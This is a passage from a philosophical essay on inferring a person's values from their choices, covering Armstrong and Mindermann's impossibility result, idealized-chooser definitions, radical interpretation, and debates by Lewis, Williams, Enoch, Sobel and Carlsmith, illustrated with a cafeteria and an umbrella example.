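It doesn't yet give the cafeteria director Joe's values, because Theorem 1 applies to the whole table, including the second row. Joe may value fruit more than cake now that he knows what is in the cake, or the leaflet may have scared him out of a lunch he would have enjoyed.

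The same ambiguity arose with coercive brain surgery. Joe's policy shows only that the leaflet and a manipulative advertisement each change what he eats for lunch, which isn't enough to say, as we would like to, that the leaflet informs him and the advertisement overrides him.

### Changing the person

Giving Joe a leaflet would not turn him into SuperReasoner. The idealization has to change Joe himself, and it can avoid the circularity if it doesn't mention R when describing the change. Brandt's repeated, vivid exposure to facts is a process of this kind, and so is running Joe's brain a thousand times faster. The critic who complained of circularity also proposed one, which doesn't refer to a utility function. It simulates a person's possible futures, asks the person in each future to advise their earlier self, and marks the future as regretted if they would advise a different action. The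 person should then choose the action least likely to lead to regret.

Some items on the usual lists, such as complete self-control, can't be described neutrally. A description of complete self-control has to specify which of Joe's urges should control the others. Thaler and Sunstein's conditions for a good decision therefore mix changes that can be described neutrally, such as supplying more information, with corrections to the planner.

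Call the altered person's policy π⁺. It may be impossible to discover in practice, but an observer's views about Joe's planner make no difference to it. (If situations include brain operations, as Armstrong and Mindermann's do, then π⁺ is itself just a distant part of π, and changing the person becomes a case of choosing situations.)

But π⁺ is a policy like any other, so every reward function is compatible with it under some planner. SuperReasoner may take the fruit because he values it. He may also value cake and leave it alone because the process that made him so clever gave him a horror of sugar. The read-off rule excludes this by treating his choices as the best ones by his values:

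$$p^*(R) = \pi^+$$

The simplest form of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that p*(R) = π. The definition's equation differs only in whose policy is on the right-hand side, so it makes the rational-planner assumption about SuperReasoner instead of Joe. When the idealization only chooses situations, the assumption applies to Joe after he has read the leaflet, but not before.

### Revealed preference with a correction added

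If the idealization changes nothing, π⁺ = π and the definition becomes Samuelson's, which economists call *revealed preference*. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is often an acceptable approximation, but point out that people who fail to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Gorman and Armstrong describe an experiment that treated clicks on links as revealed preferences and found what the experimenters called "negative engagement". People clicked because they were having trouble finding what they were looking for, so a system that maximized clicks would have made their trouble worse.

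An idealized-chooser definition would instead be based on what these people would have clicked on if they had known where everything was. This seems much better, because it is more reasonable to assume that someone is rational when they know where the links lead than when they are lost. But the improvement is hard to state without a prior idea of what counts as getting lost, which the clicks don't provide.

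The definition also leaves the actual Joe's planner p largely undetermined. Once SuperReasoner's choices have fixed R at fruit 1 and cake 0, all we know about p is that p(R) = π, its output for a single reward function. This is true of both the hasty planner, which adds 1.5 to the appeal of the front item, and the planner that takes the front item whatever Joe values. The two planners make the same choices at all of Joe's actual lunches. But if he came to value fruit at 2, the hasty planner would take fruit under both layouts, while the other would still take the front item.

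This may not bother the director. She knows that Joe loses 1 unit of value whenever the cake is in front, and she can move the fruit without knowing why he errs. The definition lets her skip the hardest part of the problem as Armstrong and Mindermann describe it, specifying the size of every bias for every person and product. She can work out Joe's errors by subtraction if she can find out what SuperReasoner would choose.

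### Reversed and empty values

The pair (−p*, −R) also fits SuperReasoner's choices perfectly. Under this sign-flipped explanation, he hates fruit and uses all his intelligence to get it, and no lunch he ate could be evidence against it. The read-off rule still excludes this explanation because it allows only the planner p*. This also excludes the sign-flipped explanation of the actual Joe. The definition therefore eliminates the sign-flipped pair, which a preference for simplicity failed to do, but it does so by stipulation and not on the evidence.

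Whether the stipulation is a cheat depends on how one reads the definition. On the constitutive reading, saying that Joe values fruit means only that his idealized self would choose it. The reversed reward function is then not a rival theory of Joe's values, because there is no fact about his values beyond what his idealized self would choose. On the evidential reading, there is such a fact. Fruit might be bad for Joe even though SuperReasoner is perversely drawn to it. The read-off rule is a guess that this isn't so, and a very plausible one, but no amount of watching SuperReasoner would confirm it.

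The constitutive reading depends on a substantive commitment as well as a choice of words, namely that people who want to help Joe should give him what his idealized self would pick. Nearly everyone would accept this commitment, and nobody inferred it from Joe's behaviour. To see its role, imagine a mirror-image theory on which Joe values whatever SuperReasoner would avoid. If the director adopted this theory and also tried to give Joe as little as possible of what he "values", she would serve the same lunches as before, because the two reversals cancel. She would harm Joe only if she adopted the theory and still tried to give him what he "values".

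The read-off rule doesn't remove the milder ambiguities that arise even with a rational planner. Rescaling SuperReasoner's values is still harmless, but a reward function that makes everything equally good also satisfies the rule. Taken literally, the rule is therefore consistent with SuperReasoner not caring about anything, and a director who concluded this would stop worrying about the layout.

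A sensible definition would let SuperReasoner, the idealized chooser, say that he doesn't mind which option he gets, or would test whether adding a penny to one option changes his choice. If it instead required his choice to be strictly better than the alternatives, then whichever of two identical slices of cake he took would count as the better one.

The rule can also leave the strength of preferences undetermined. If the menu also includes soup, SuperReasoner might rank fruit first, cake second and soup last. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, as do rewards of 10, 1 and 0. A coin toss for fruit or soup is worth 5 under both sets of rewards, so he should choose a certain cake over the toss under the first set and the toss over the cake under the second. The definition can distinguish the two sets only if the idealized choices include gambles.

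### Asking the idealized self

Railton and Yudkowsky are interested in what the idealized self wants or wishes, which his actions may not show. The obvious way to find out is to ask him. The read-off rule then needs a planner for speech, which takes his values and produces a statement about them.

The rule has to assume that this planner is honest, or that he wants the director to know what he values, rather than that he is rational. A rational speaker says whatever will have the best consequences by his own values, and that is only sometimes the truth. If SuperReasoner wants the director to admire his restraint, he may recommend fruit while valuing cake. The sign flip also reappears, because a consistent liar with reversed values gives the same answers as an honest speaker. The reversal could also be in the vocabulary, if SuperReasoner used "better" to mean *worse*.

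*Normative assumptions*, an essay on what could make up for the missing information about values, considers training a machine on people's statements along with a database of which statements are lies or half-truths. But the labels are also statements by people, so if other people do the labelling, the machine judges one group's biased remarks by another group's. The essay still presents a definition of values built on this procedure as somewhat useful, though it predicts "hideous" failures in unusual cases.

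*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) is the classic philosophical discussion of what an interpreter must assume. Lewis imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how Karl would behave under other conditions, and wants to work out what Karl believes, desires and means by his words. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine these other facts, to the extent that they do, rather than proposing a practical method.

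Lewis proposes six constraints, several of which concern speech alone. Karl's attitudes should include those that make up a convention of truthfulness, such as a desire not to shout the word for "lion" unless there is a lion, and a belief that the people he talks to have the same desire. Under the "Manifestation Principle", Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy. Lewis wanted a companion principle for desires but did not quite see how to state one. A definition of value based on an adviser's statements needs that missing principle, even if it stipulates that the adviser is very clever.

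An interpreter also can't establish the meanings first and turn to the attitudes later. *Radical Interpretation* takes much of its inspiration from the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains why. The interpreter can't start with detailed knowledge of a speaker's beliefs and intentions, so a theory of what the speaker's sentences mean has to specify some of those beliefs at the same time.

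### The case for charity

Davidson and Lewis also give what is probably the best defence of assuming that the idealized chooser is rational. They argue that being roughly rational is part of having beliefs and desires at all, so an interpreter who treats Karl as rational is not making a risky guess about him.

Two of Lewis's constraints express this. The *Rationalization Principle* requires that Karl's attitudes give him good reasons for what he does. His action at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of those open to him, given the beliefs and desires the interpreter ascribes to him. The *Principle of Charity* requires that he believe and desire roughly what he ought to. In Davidson's words, the interpreter looks for a theory on which Karl is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Lewis thinks these principles belong to common sense and implicitly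 define belief and desire, so something counts as Karl's system of beliefs and desires only if it more or less conforms to them. The claim that nearly every human being has such a system is then empirical, though we take it for granted.

If this is right, the sign-flipped SuperReasoner isn't a possible person with bad habits, because a state that makes someone work tirelessly to get fruit is not a hatred of fruit, even if it is labeled that way in the algebra. The read-off rule applies the ordinary concept of desire to SuperReasoner because his choices are free of the ignorance and haste that obscure Joe's.

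Lewis allows that people can be irrational. His *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983) compares them to the Texas Instruments 58C, a pocket calculator. If a certain hardware state stores a particular number in register 17 in calculators of this type, it does so even in a defective one where the state has different effects. Similarly, Karl may desire fame because he is in a state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people, even if it doesn't lead him to act like someone who wants fame. For the same reason, Joe could want fruit even if he reliably grabs the front item.

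This suggests an alternative to idealizing. Lewis's interpreter looks for the scheme that makes the best sense overall of Karl, other people like him, and some of the ways they might have been. Whatever attitudes the best scheme assigns to Karl are his, by definition. SuperReasoner is at most one of the people Joe might have been, and it isn't obvious that the director should ignore all the others. Lewis's approach doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. If several schemes tie for best but differ on what Karl wants, he thinks Karl's wants are indeterminate to that extent.

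Charity also makes *Joe's* values depend partly on the interpreter's, which is awkward because idealized-chooser definitions were supposed to tie a person's good to that person's own motivations. When Lewis says that Karl should desire what he ought to, he means by the interpreter's standards, and he asks whether it would be better to go by an opinion that we don't hold. His improved version of the principle allows for differences in upbringing, since Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. But it still assumes that Karl and the interpreter share approximately the same basic values, so a director who loves fruit has some reason to conclude that Joe does too. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* makes the related point that three charitable people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would interpret the same woman in three different ways.

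### Coherent but deviant

An interpreter could avoid importing her own values by dropping that part of charity and requiring only that Karl's attitudes be coherent. Such coherence, however a person came to have the attitudes, is called *structural rationality*. This requirement is too weak, because a rational planner uses both beliefs and values, and the two can change together.

Suppose that SuperReasoner chooses his lunch for its effect on his health. He may value health at 1 and illness at 0, and believe that fruit has a 90% chance of keeping him healthy and cake a 10% chance. Fruit then has an expected value of 0.9 and cake 0.1. The expected values are the same if he values illness at 1 and health at 0, and believes that fruit has a 90% chance of making him ill and cake a 10% chance. He is perfectly rational in both cases, so the reversed values are possible even without a reversed planner.

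If SuperReasoner has full information, and so knows that fruit is healthy, he can't be choosing it in the hope of becoming ill. The assumption of rationality alone can't rule out that motive. But idealization can only give him the evidence. To conclude that he now has the correct belief, the interpreter must also make the charitable assumption that he responds to evidence as he should.

Some philosophers hoped that mathematics would make this unnecessary. Representation theorems show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can calculate degrees of belief and strengths of desire that would produce them. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that the existing theorems leave the answer open, demand too much of the person, or require information the interpreter couldn't have. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, which both Davidson and Lewis relied on, preferences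 constrain a combination of probability and utility without separating the two. So they may not show whether someone thinks it more likely that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, or that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen.

Leonard Savage's theory does separate them, but it requires preferences about acts that couldn't exist, such as one with the same consequence whether a meteorite wipes out humanity or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. According to the paper, it is doubtful that even ideally rational agents would satisfy such conditions, so replacing Joe with SuperReasoner wouldn't be enough to make the theorem apply. Elliott likewise concludes in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires, despite the theorems.

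The most elaborate version of the problem comes from a sketch by Lewis, which *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops into a proof. Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up so he can catch them. On the sensible interpretation, he wants to be rich and believes he lives in a normal world. On the deviant one, he believes the world behaves normally only in a bubble a few hundred miles across, and he wants to be rich in a world like that. Both interpretations make it rational for him to hit the seesaw.

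To generalize this, Williams groups together possible worlds that Karl's evidence and immediate actions can't distinguish. In Jeffrey's theory the value of an action X is an average over these groups Y:

$$v(X) = \sum_{Y} p(Y \mid X)\, v(X \wedge Y)$$

Only a group's total probability and average value affect the result. For example, a group might consist of a normal world with probability 0.4 and value 10 and a bubble world with probability 0.1 and value 0. Its total probability is 0.5 and its average value is 8. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities and values, Karl comes to believe in the bubble, but the group's total probability and average value are unchanged, and so is everything he does. Williams shows that this remains true as Karl acquires new evidence.

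The simple swap doesn't work in *causal decision theory*, which evaluates actions by what they would bring about and considers different hypotheses about the causal background separately. In one of Williams's examples, the swap changes an action's value from about 8 to about −45. He then finds a larger rearrangement that does preserve Karl's choices, by exchanging whole background hypotheses along with the values attached to them.

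Although the two Karls act alike, they might want different things from a helper who can do more than they can, so the puzzle isn't only about sceptics. Suppose Joe pays a charity to plant trees on another continent and sees only the photographs it sends him. On one interpretation, he believes the trees exist and wants them. On a deviant interpretation in Williams's style, he believes there are only photographs and is happy to pay for them. A helper who accepted the first interpretation would plant trees, while one who accepted the second could save the money by sending only photographs.

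A fully informed chooser should be harder to misinterpret, because he has evidence about whether the trees exist. But Williams argues that even unlimited options would not settle how to interpret a choice. If God offers an agent a choice between any proposition and its negation, all the agent immediately does is indicate an answer to God, so the interpreter still has to know what the agent believes will follow. The same argument applies to SuperReasoner if he chooses between whole lives by pressing a button.

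Coherence also depends on a judgement about which differences between situations matter. Nobody thinks it incoherent to prefer cereal in the morning and curry at lunch. *Normative assumptions* compares people who pay more for something after hearing a high random number with people who pay more after the seller compliments them. The first looks like a bias, but the second is less clear, and paying more might be rational if the whole exchange were broadcast to the world. A reply to the essay applies this to the standard demonstration of irrationality, in which someone with circular preferences pays again and again to end up where they began. That person could be paying for the enjoyment of making the choices. We don't believe this because it isn't the sort of thing people care about, but we can't learn what people care about from logic or from the person's policy.

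In *The Nature of Representation*, a 2015 interview with Imperfect Cognitions, Williams says that arguments like his show that "wild and crazy" interpretations can meet the same constraints as sensible ones. His usual response is to look for more constraints, as Lewis did when he suggested that some contents are inherently more eligible than others to be what a thought is about. In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), he holds that the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person most rational, but he adds to the physical facts further basic facts about which beliefs a person's evidence justifies and which actions their beliefs and desires justify. Karl's evidence presumably doesn't justify believing in the bubble, so the deviant interpretation makes him less rational and is therefore incorrect. A machine trying to learn Joe's values would need to have those standards of justification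 already, since it couldn't infer them from either Joe's choices or SuperReasoner's.

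## How the ambiguity moves into the choice of idealization

The read-off rule turns SuperReasoner's choices into values for Joe. But it doesn't specify how to construct SuperReasoner from Joe, and the resulting values can depend entirely on that step.

To study it separately, treat an idealization as a map i that takes the policy a person follows and returns the policy their idealized self would follow:

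$$i(\pi) = \pi^+$$

This is a simplification, because two people who behave identically now might behave differently once informed. But it suits an observer whose only evidence is behaviour, which is the case Theorem 1 covers.

### Any values from some idealization

Theorem 1 has a counterpart for idealizations. For any policy π and any reward function R, some idealization turns π into a policy that is optimal for R. Armstrong and Mindermann don't state this result. It is an original derivation from their definitions, and a very short one. Let i be the map that turns every policy into p*(R), the policy that the rational planner produces from R. Then

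$$i(\pi) = p^*(R)$$

whatever π was, and p*(R) is optimal for R by the definition of the rational planner.

The proof works like that of Theorem 1, but with an idealization that ignores the person instead of a planner that ignores the person's values. If the idealization turns everybody into a fruit-eater, it replaces Joe more than it corrects him. But a less crude map, which turns π into p*(R) and leaves every other policy unchanged, would work just as well. From the outside, this map looks like a treatment for one particular failing.

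Choosing an idealization can even amount to choosing a planner. A planner p leads from values to behaviour, mistakes included, and an idealization that undoes exactly those mistakes satisfies

$$i(p(R)) = p^*(R)$$

for every R. Suppose there are finitely many policies and i never turns two of them into the same one. Then we can run i backwards, and only one planner fits the equation, namely the one that plans rationally and then applies i in reverse. If i changes nothing, p is the rational planner. If i reverses every choice between two dishes, p is the planner that always picks the worse one.

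### 256 ways to idealize Joe

The cafeteria example has four policies: always cake, always fruit, always the front item and always the back item. An idealization maps each policy to one of these four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 idealizations. Joe always takes the front item, so what an idealization implies about his values depends only on where it sends that policy. Sixty-four idealizations send it to "always cake", 64 to "always fruit" and 64 to "always the back item", and the other 64 leave it unchanged. Someone who thought all 256 equally likely would learn nothing about Joe's values from his lunches.

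Most of these maps are absurd, so it is natural to impose conditions. "Always cake" and "always fruit" are already consistent preferences between the dishes, so perhaps an idealization should leave them unchanged. If an idealization removes all of a person's errors, applying it a second time should change nothing. Only 11 maps meet both conditions.

| "Always the front item" becomes | "Always the back item" can become | Maps |
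|---|---|---|
| Always cake | Always cake, always fruit, or itself | 3 |
| Always fruit | Always cake, always fruit, or itself | 3 |
| Itself | Always cake, always fruit, always the front item, or itself | 4 |
| Always the back item | Itself only | 1 |

The middle column follows from the second condition, which requires an idealization to leave unchanged any policy it produces. For instance, if an idealization turns front-taking into "always cake", it can't also turn back-taking into front-taking, because applying it a second time would turn that front-taking into "always cake".

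All four verdicts are still possible. "Front" has the most maps, but only because those maps differ in how they treat people who take the back item, and Joe doesn't take it. The condition about consistent policies is also questionable. If Joe had always eaten cake because nobody told him what was in it, an idealization that informed him ought to be allowed to change his policy. So the two conditions fail to settle Joe's case, even though one of them is arguably too strict.

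### Treating cake and fruit alike

A fair idealization would presumably not favour either dish in advance, but this requirement rules out every verdict the cafeteria director was hoping for.

Let σ be the operation that swaps cake and fruit everywhere, both in the layouts and in what the person takes. It turns "always cake" into "always fruit" and the reverse, but it leaves "always the front item" and "always the back item" unchanged. An idealization treats the dishes alike if swapping them before idealizing has the same result as swapping them afterwards:

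$$i(\sigma(\pi)) = \sigma(i(\pi))$$

Let π be Joe's policy of taking the front item. Since σ(π) = π, the equation becomes i(π) = σ(i(π)), so the swap must also leave Joe's idealized policy unchanged. Only "take the front item" and "take the back item" have that property. An even-handed idealization of Joe's choices at these lunches therefore can't yield a preference for fruit or for cake.

Three of the 11 maps are even-handed. Two leave Joe's policy as it is and one reverses it. Economists who purify preferences usually want a verdict that doesn't depend on the display, which here means "always cake" or "always fruit". If their only evidence is Joe's choices under the two layouts, they can get that verdict only from an idealization biased towards one of the dishes. Having the idealized Joe toss a coin would be even-handed, but it would give no verdict between cake and fruit.

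The hasty planner is an example of how the information gets lost. It adds 1.5 to the appeal of the front item, so Joe takes that item whether he values fruit at 1 and cake at 0 or the other way round. No map from policies to policies could undo this, because it would have to send the same policy, taking the front item, to "always fruit" in one case and "always cake" in the other.

Richer data could break the tie. Joe needed a payment of just over 0.5 to take fruit from the back, but just over 2.5 to take cake from there. Swapping the dishes swaps these figures, so the record that includes them is no longer symmetric between fruit and cake. An even-handed idealization can now assign "always fruit" to Joe and "always cake" to a man with the opposite figures. It could equally do the reverse, because the counterpart of Theorem 1 applies to the longer record too. The payments make it possible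 to favour fruit without bias, but someone still has to explain why a payment is evidence of taste.

### Simple idealizations

Preferring short descriptions didn't help to choose a planner, and it doesn't help much to choose an idealization. "Change nothing" is about as short as an idealization can be, and implies that Joe values frontness. "Reverse every choice" is nearly as short, and implies that he values being at the back. "Replace every policy with always fruit" isn't long either. But "give Joe complete and vivid knowledge of his options" is short in English only because the reader already knows roughly what it means. A program that carried it out would have to contain a model of Joe and a lot of information about cake.

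Proposition 8, that a sign-flipped pair is about as simple as the original, also has a counterpart for idealizations. Adding "then reverse every choice" to the end of any idealization of Joe lengthens it by a few symbols and gives the opposite verdict.

The two conditions from the last count exclude plain reversal, since it turns "always cake" into "always fruit" and reversing twice restores the original policy. But "change nothing" passes every test so far. It leaves the consistent policies alone, applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, it treats cake and fruit alike, and no idealization is simpler. The tests therefore favour the idealization under which nobody ever makes a mistake, which is Samuelson's revealed preference. Anyone who thinks Joe might be making a mistake needs another reason for choosing an idealization.

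### What the move could gain

The uncertainty about Joe's planner has become uncertainty about how to idealize him. This could still be progress if people have better grounds for choosing idealizations than for choosing planners, and there is some reason to think they do.

One possible ground is the person's own standards. Joe probably can't say how much the display affects him, but he may well have a view about whether it should. He may also think he chooses better when nobody is queuing behind him. Sobel describes a proposal of this kind, Connie Rosati's "two-tier internalism", which is based on the desires people would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative, at least when sober and aware. Yudkowsky's phrase "more the people we wished we were" also makes the idealization depend partly on the person's own wishes. If Joe says display order shouldn't matter to him, the verdicts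 "front" and "back" drop out, leaving 6 of the 11 maps. Three favour cake and three favour fruit, so the director still needs evidence from elsewhere.

A designer could also specify an idealization physically, without mentioning what Joe values. The specification might be to simulate Joe's brain for a week with the leaflet about ingredients, as much tasting as he likes and no queue, and then to record what he takes. Observers who disagreed about Joe's values would still get the same record, and nobody would have to measure his biases, because the simulation would already include them. But "replace every policy with always fruit" is just as definite, so being definite isn't enough to justify an idealization. A physical specification determines what the idealized Joe would do, but not whether the week of tasting improved his judgement or just put him off cake.

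Perhaps nobody needs to choose a single idealization. The director could consider several and act only where they agree. Suppose the menu has four items and she considers three idealized versions of Joe.

| Idealized Joe | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Knows everything about the ingredients | Fruit, soup, cake, stale cake |
| Has eaten each dish for a month | Fruit, cake, soup, stale cake |
| Has an hour to decide and no queue | Soup, fruit, cake, stale cake |

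The three Joes agree about four of the six pairs of dishes. They all rank fruit above cake and stale cake last. They disagree about whether soup ranks above fruit and whether it ranks above cake. So the director can display the fruit ahead of the cake and throw the stale cake away without deciding which Joe to trust, but she can't place the soup by relying on what they agree about.

If she used a majority vote, fruit would beat soup two to one, but that result depends on how many versions of each kind she included. Adding another unhurried Joe with the same ranking as the first would tie the vote. Duplicates can't change whether the Joes are unanimous, but if she added a single idealized Joe who preferred cake to fruit, they would no longer all rank fruit above cake. If she admitted every possible idealization, there would be no unanimous verdicts, since for any ranking there is some idealization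 that produces it.

Agreement is therefore useful only among the idealizations on some shortlist, though the shortlist doesn't always have to be precise. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his possible idealized selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could. Since none of the remotely plausible ones would, he concludes that devoting his resources to eating bricks would be a mistake for him, however much those selves might differ on other things. His shortlist is the "remotely plausible" selves, but almost any sensible list would lead to the same conclusion about bricks. A shortlist is harder to draw up for questions on which thoughtful people reach different conclusions.

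### Whose standards apply

Joe's opinions about how he ought to choose can depend on how the options are presented, just as his choices of lunch do. This is a problem for using his own standards of improvement, which looked like the best way to keep the shortlist from being somebody else's. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of survey questions affects how people assess their own values, and that people have partial blind spots about their own biases. They conclude that one can't simply use a person's own assessment of their rationality, because it varies with the person's history and with how someone presents the issue. If Joe approved of whichever idealization the director described first, she would be influencing his choice through the order of the options, as she did in the cafeteria.

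Carlsmith adds difficulties that would arise even if people answered such questions consistently. A person can be torn about how to be idealized, just as they can about ordinary choices. Telling them to resolve this by the ideal procedure is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to choose one by voting under the best system.

Suppose also that a man wants a colleague to suffer but wishes he didn't want this. Most idealizations would keep the wish and drop the desire. But both are desires, and it isn't obvious why a desire about desires should take priority. Railton, Yudkowsky and most of us would side with the wish, but perhaps because it is kinder. Someone could also have a kind desire and wish to be rid of it.

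Another problem is that if a person's present standards determine the idealization, those standards can't be wrong, though people ordinarily treat them as fallible. Someone may endorse a method of moral reflection, discover that it would lead them to give up something they cherish, and decide that the method must be flawed. Others might endorse a method that would lock in their present beliefs before they had learned very much. Saying that they wouldn't want to use that method if they were better informed appeals to an idealization they haven't chosen.

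Requiring that the idealized person endorse the standards used to idealize him is far too easy a test, because conflicting idealizations can each pass it. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his idealization includes reading the novel, he will endorse that idealization because he will believe the novel opened his eyes. If it leaves the novel out, he will endorse that idealization too, because he will be glad to have avoided being brainwashed.

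The cafeteria example shows how weak the test is. Suppose each idealized Joe approves of an idealization whenever it leads the actual Joe to the policy that the idealized Joe follows. Then each of the 256 maps produces a Joe who approves of it, and there are still 64 maps for each verdict. A more critical Joe might reject some maps, but only by applying a standard that didn't come from the test.

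One could instead have other versions of the person check each step. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, who can take a step only if ten other copies would endorse it after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then asks why not use a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of checking. Any stopping point seems arbitrary, because a longer process might reveal that the shorter one was a mistake.

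One might reply that the results could converge. If a hundred copies, a thousand copies and several different methods of checking all arrived at the same values, it wouldn't matter where one stopped. This could turn out to be true of some people, but it is an empirical hope, and even the order in which someone learns things might affect the values they end up with. Carlsmith also allows that a definition can tolerate some vagueness. Some people are bald, for example, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs it takes not to be.

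The regress is less of a problem for people who only want to do better than they are doing now. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested idealizing in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next. A person might first remove the threat of extinction or some destructive conflicts, then let their safer and less distracted self decide how to continue. Carlsmith agreed that this was a reasonable version to defer to. But the commenter thought even the early steps involve value judgements, because a person's desires conflict and a change of circumstances can strengthen some at the expense of others. The commenter accepted idealization as a heuristic for finding out what is good, but didn't think it worked as a definition.

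### Why idealize at all

An economist who chooses an idealization by its results lets their own opinion determine the verdict. If one version of SuperReasoner takes the front item and another picks the healthier lunch, the economist may judge the second to be the better idealization because its lunch is healthier. SuperReasoner's choice then adds nothing to the opinion about lunch that the economist already held.

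Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, develops this into a dilemma. A theory that bases people's good on their actual desires is clearly motivated, but its verdicts are often terrible, because people want things that turn out badly for them. Idealized desires give better verdicts, but the watch analogy was meant to show that someone who thinks desires *make* things good lacks the natural reason for idealizing them. Enoch doesn't accept good verdicts as a sufficient reason either, since many different theories could in principle deliver the same ones. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, whom Sobel quotes, thinks there are so many possible idealizations that nobody can choose between them without looking at their results, and that this requires an independent standard. The counterpart of Theorem 1 gives him some support, since the possible idealizations include one for every result.

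David Lewis suggested that ordinary practice could justify idealizing. People who aren't sure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully, and they trust their reaction more once they have. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps to detect them. But Enoch exempts philosophers who openly revise the ordinary idea of value. Sobel points out that this exemption covers many prominent idealizers, including Brandt and Railton, which greatly weakens Enoch's conclusion.

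Sobel also doubts that idealizers choose their conditions to get the results they want. It is notoriously hard to know what a fully informed person would want, so full information would be a strange choice for someone who had already decided on the answer. Similarly, the ice cream tester can work double-blind, so that nobody knows which flavour the procedure will favour. The tester takes precautions to give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and that reason holds whichever flavour the taster prefers.

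Enoch thinks the spirit of these theories favours actual desires, because the theories are supposed to connect what is good for people with who they really are. Sobel finds this unconvincing. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse their advice because it might produce desires that weren't truly one's own. People can also feel alienated from desires they actually have. Enoch stood by his objection in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

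Sobel's argument seems stronger than his opponent's where information is concerned. His account also gives the director a way to reject idealizations without first looking at where they lead, which the formal conditions didn't. "Replace every policy with always fruit" and "reverse every choice" both fail, because neither gives Joe a more accurate idea of his lunch. But if Joe knows exactly what cake and fruit are like and still takes whatever is in front, accuracy gives no reason to change him further. Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how much the roles of idealization in a subjectivist theory can differ. That fits this case, since a reason to inform Joe need not be a reason to make him consistent.

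### Choosing among hypothetical selves

Carlsmith suspects that idealization gets some of its appeal from cases that are too easy. Fred asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B, so he only needs to know where it is. In harder cases the person's values conflict, and the idealization is supposed to determine what the person values overall. More facts may not be enough for this. If, as many subjectivists believe, people can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone, then they couldn't do it even if they knew *all* the facts.

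Carlsmith illustrates the difficulty by imagining a fully informed version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The being says they compute something he can't explain, which is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and the being warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously serious mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same idealization. He still doesn't know whether his idealized self has seen something precious or gone wrong, and there may be no further fact about which it is.

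Carlsmith concludes that people have to choose which of their hypothetical selves to listen to, if any. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that the friend didn't have to accept that self's authority. It would be a fact about the friend that he'd become like Voldemort under certain conditions, and he could decide how to respond to it. Even if every idealization gave the same result, people would still have to choose whether to accept it. Carlsmith still finds idealized selves useful as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and see other people's lives clearly, and he is inclined to listen to it, partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is.

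If Joe can rightly reject what SuperReasoner would choose, then SuperReasoner's choice doesn't by itself make anything valuable to Joe, which is a serious problem for an idealized-chooser definition on the constitutive reading. A defender could reply that a good idealization would already include Joe's reasons for rejecting it, so any idealized self he can rightly reject isn't the correct one. But this reply brings back the question of which idealization is correct. It also makes the definition hard to refute, since its defenders can dismiss any unwelcome SuperReasoner as insufficiently ideal.

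Carlsmith's position also creates a problem, mainly for people who want to help somebody else. The cafeteria director has to put something at the front tomorrow, even if Joe hasn't decided which of his possible selves has authority over him. She could ask him to decide, but his answer would be more behaviour, and it might depend on the order in which she described the selves. Carlsmith expects such choices to differ from arbitrary picking, if only because the chooser isn't indifferent, but he says he has no worked-out account of how. But Joe isn't indifferent about lunch either, since he pays a small premium for the front item.

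## Correcting what the chooser knows

Supplying missing information is the easiest correction in an idealization to defend, and it seems to require no view about how the chooser plans. Both advantages are clearest when the chooser lacks a single fact, such as whether it will rain.

### The umbrella left at home

Suppose Ann and Ben each take an umbrella only if the chance of rain p, times the loss L from getting wet, exceeds the cost c of carrying it:

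$$pL > c$$

Ann thinks the chance of rain is 0.1, and getting wet would be 5 times as bad for her as carrying the umbrella. For her, pL is 0.5c, so she leaves it at home. Ben thinks the chance is 0.9, but getting wet would be only 0.8 times as bad for him as carrying the umbrella. For him, pL is 0.72c, so he leaves his at home too. Then a neighbour tells them it will certainly rain. With p at 1, Ann takes her umbrella because pL is now 5c, but Ben still leaves his at home because pL is only 0.8c.

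An observer who saw them both set out without umbrellas could not have predicted this. The observer could infer only that L/c is at most 1/p, but the informed choice depends on whether L/c is above 1. To predict that choice, an observer has to separate what people believe from what they want, even when they plan perfectly well given their beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the beliefs are part of the planner.

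An easy way round the problem here is to tell people that it will rain and watch what they do, but they may not fully believe it. Ann takes the umbrella only if she thinks the chance of rain is above 0.2. If she half-trusts the neighbour who tells her it will rain, and her estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.15, she will leave the umbrella at home again. An observer who thinks she is now informed will conclude that she doesn't much mind getting wet. The method therefore assumes something about her planner, that she believes what she is told. This assumption is mild, and the observer could weaken it further by showing her the weather outside.

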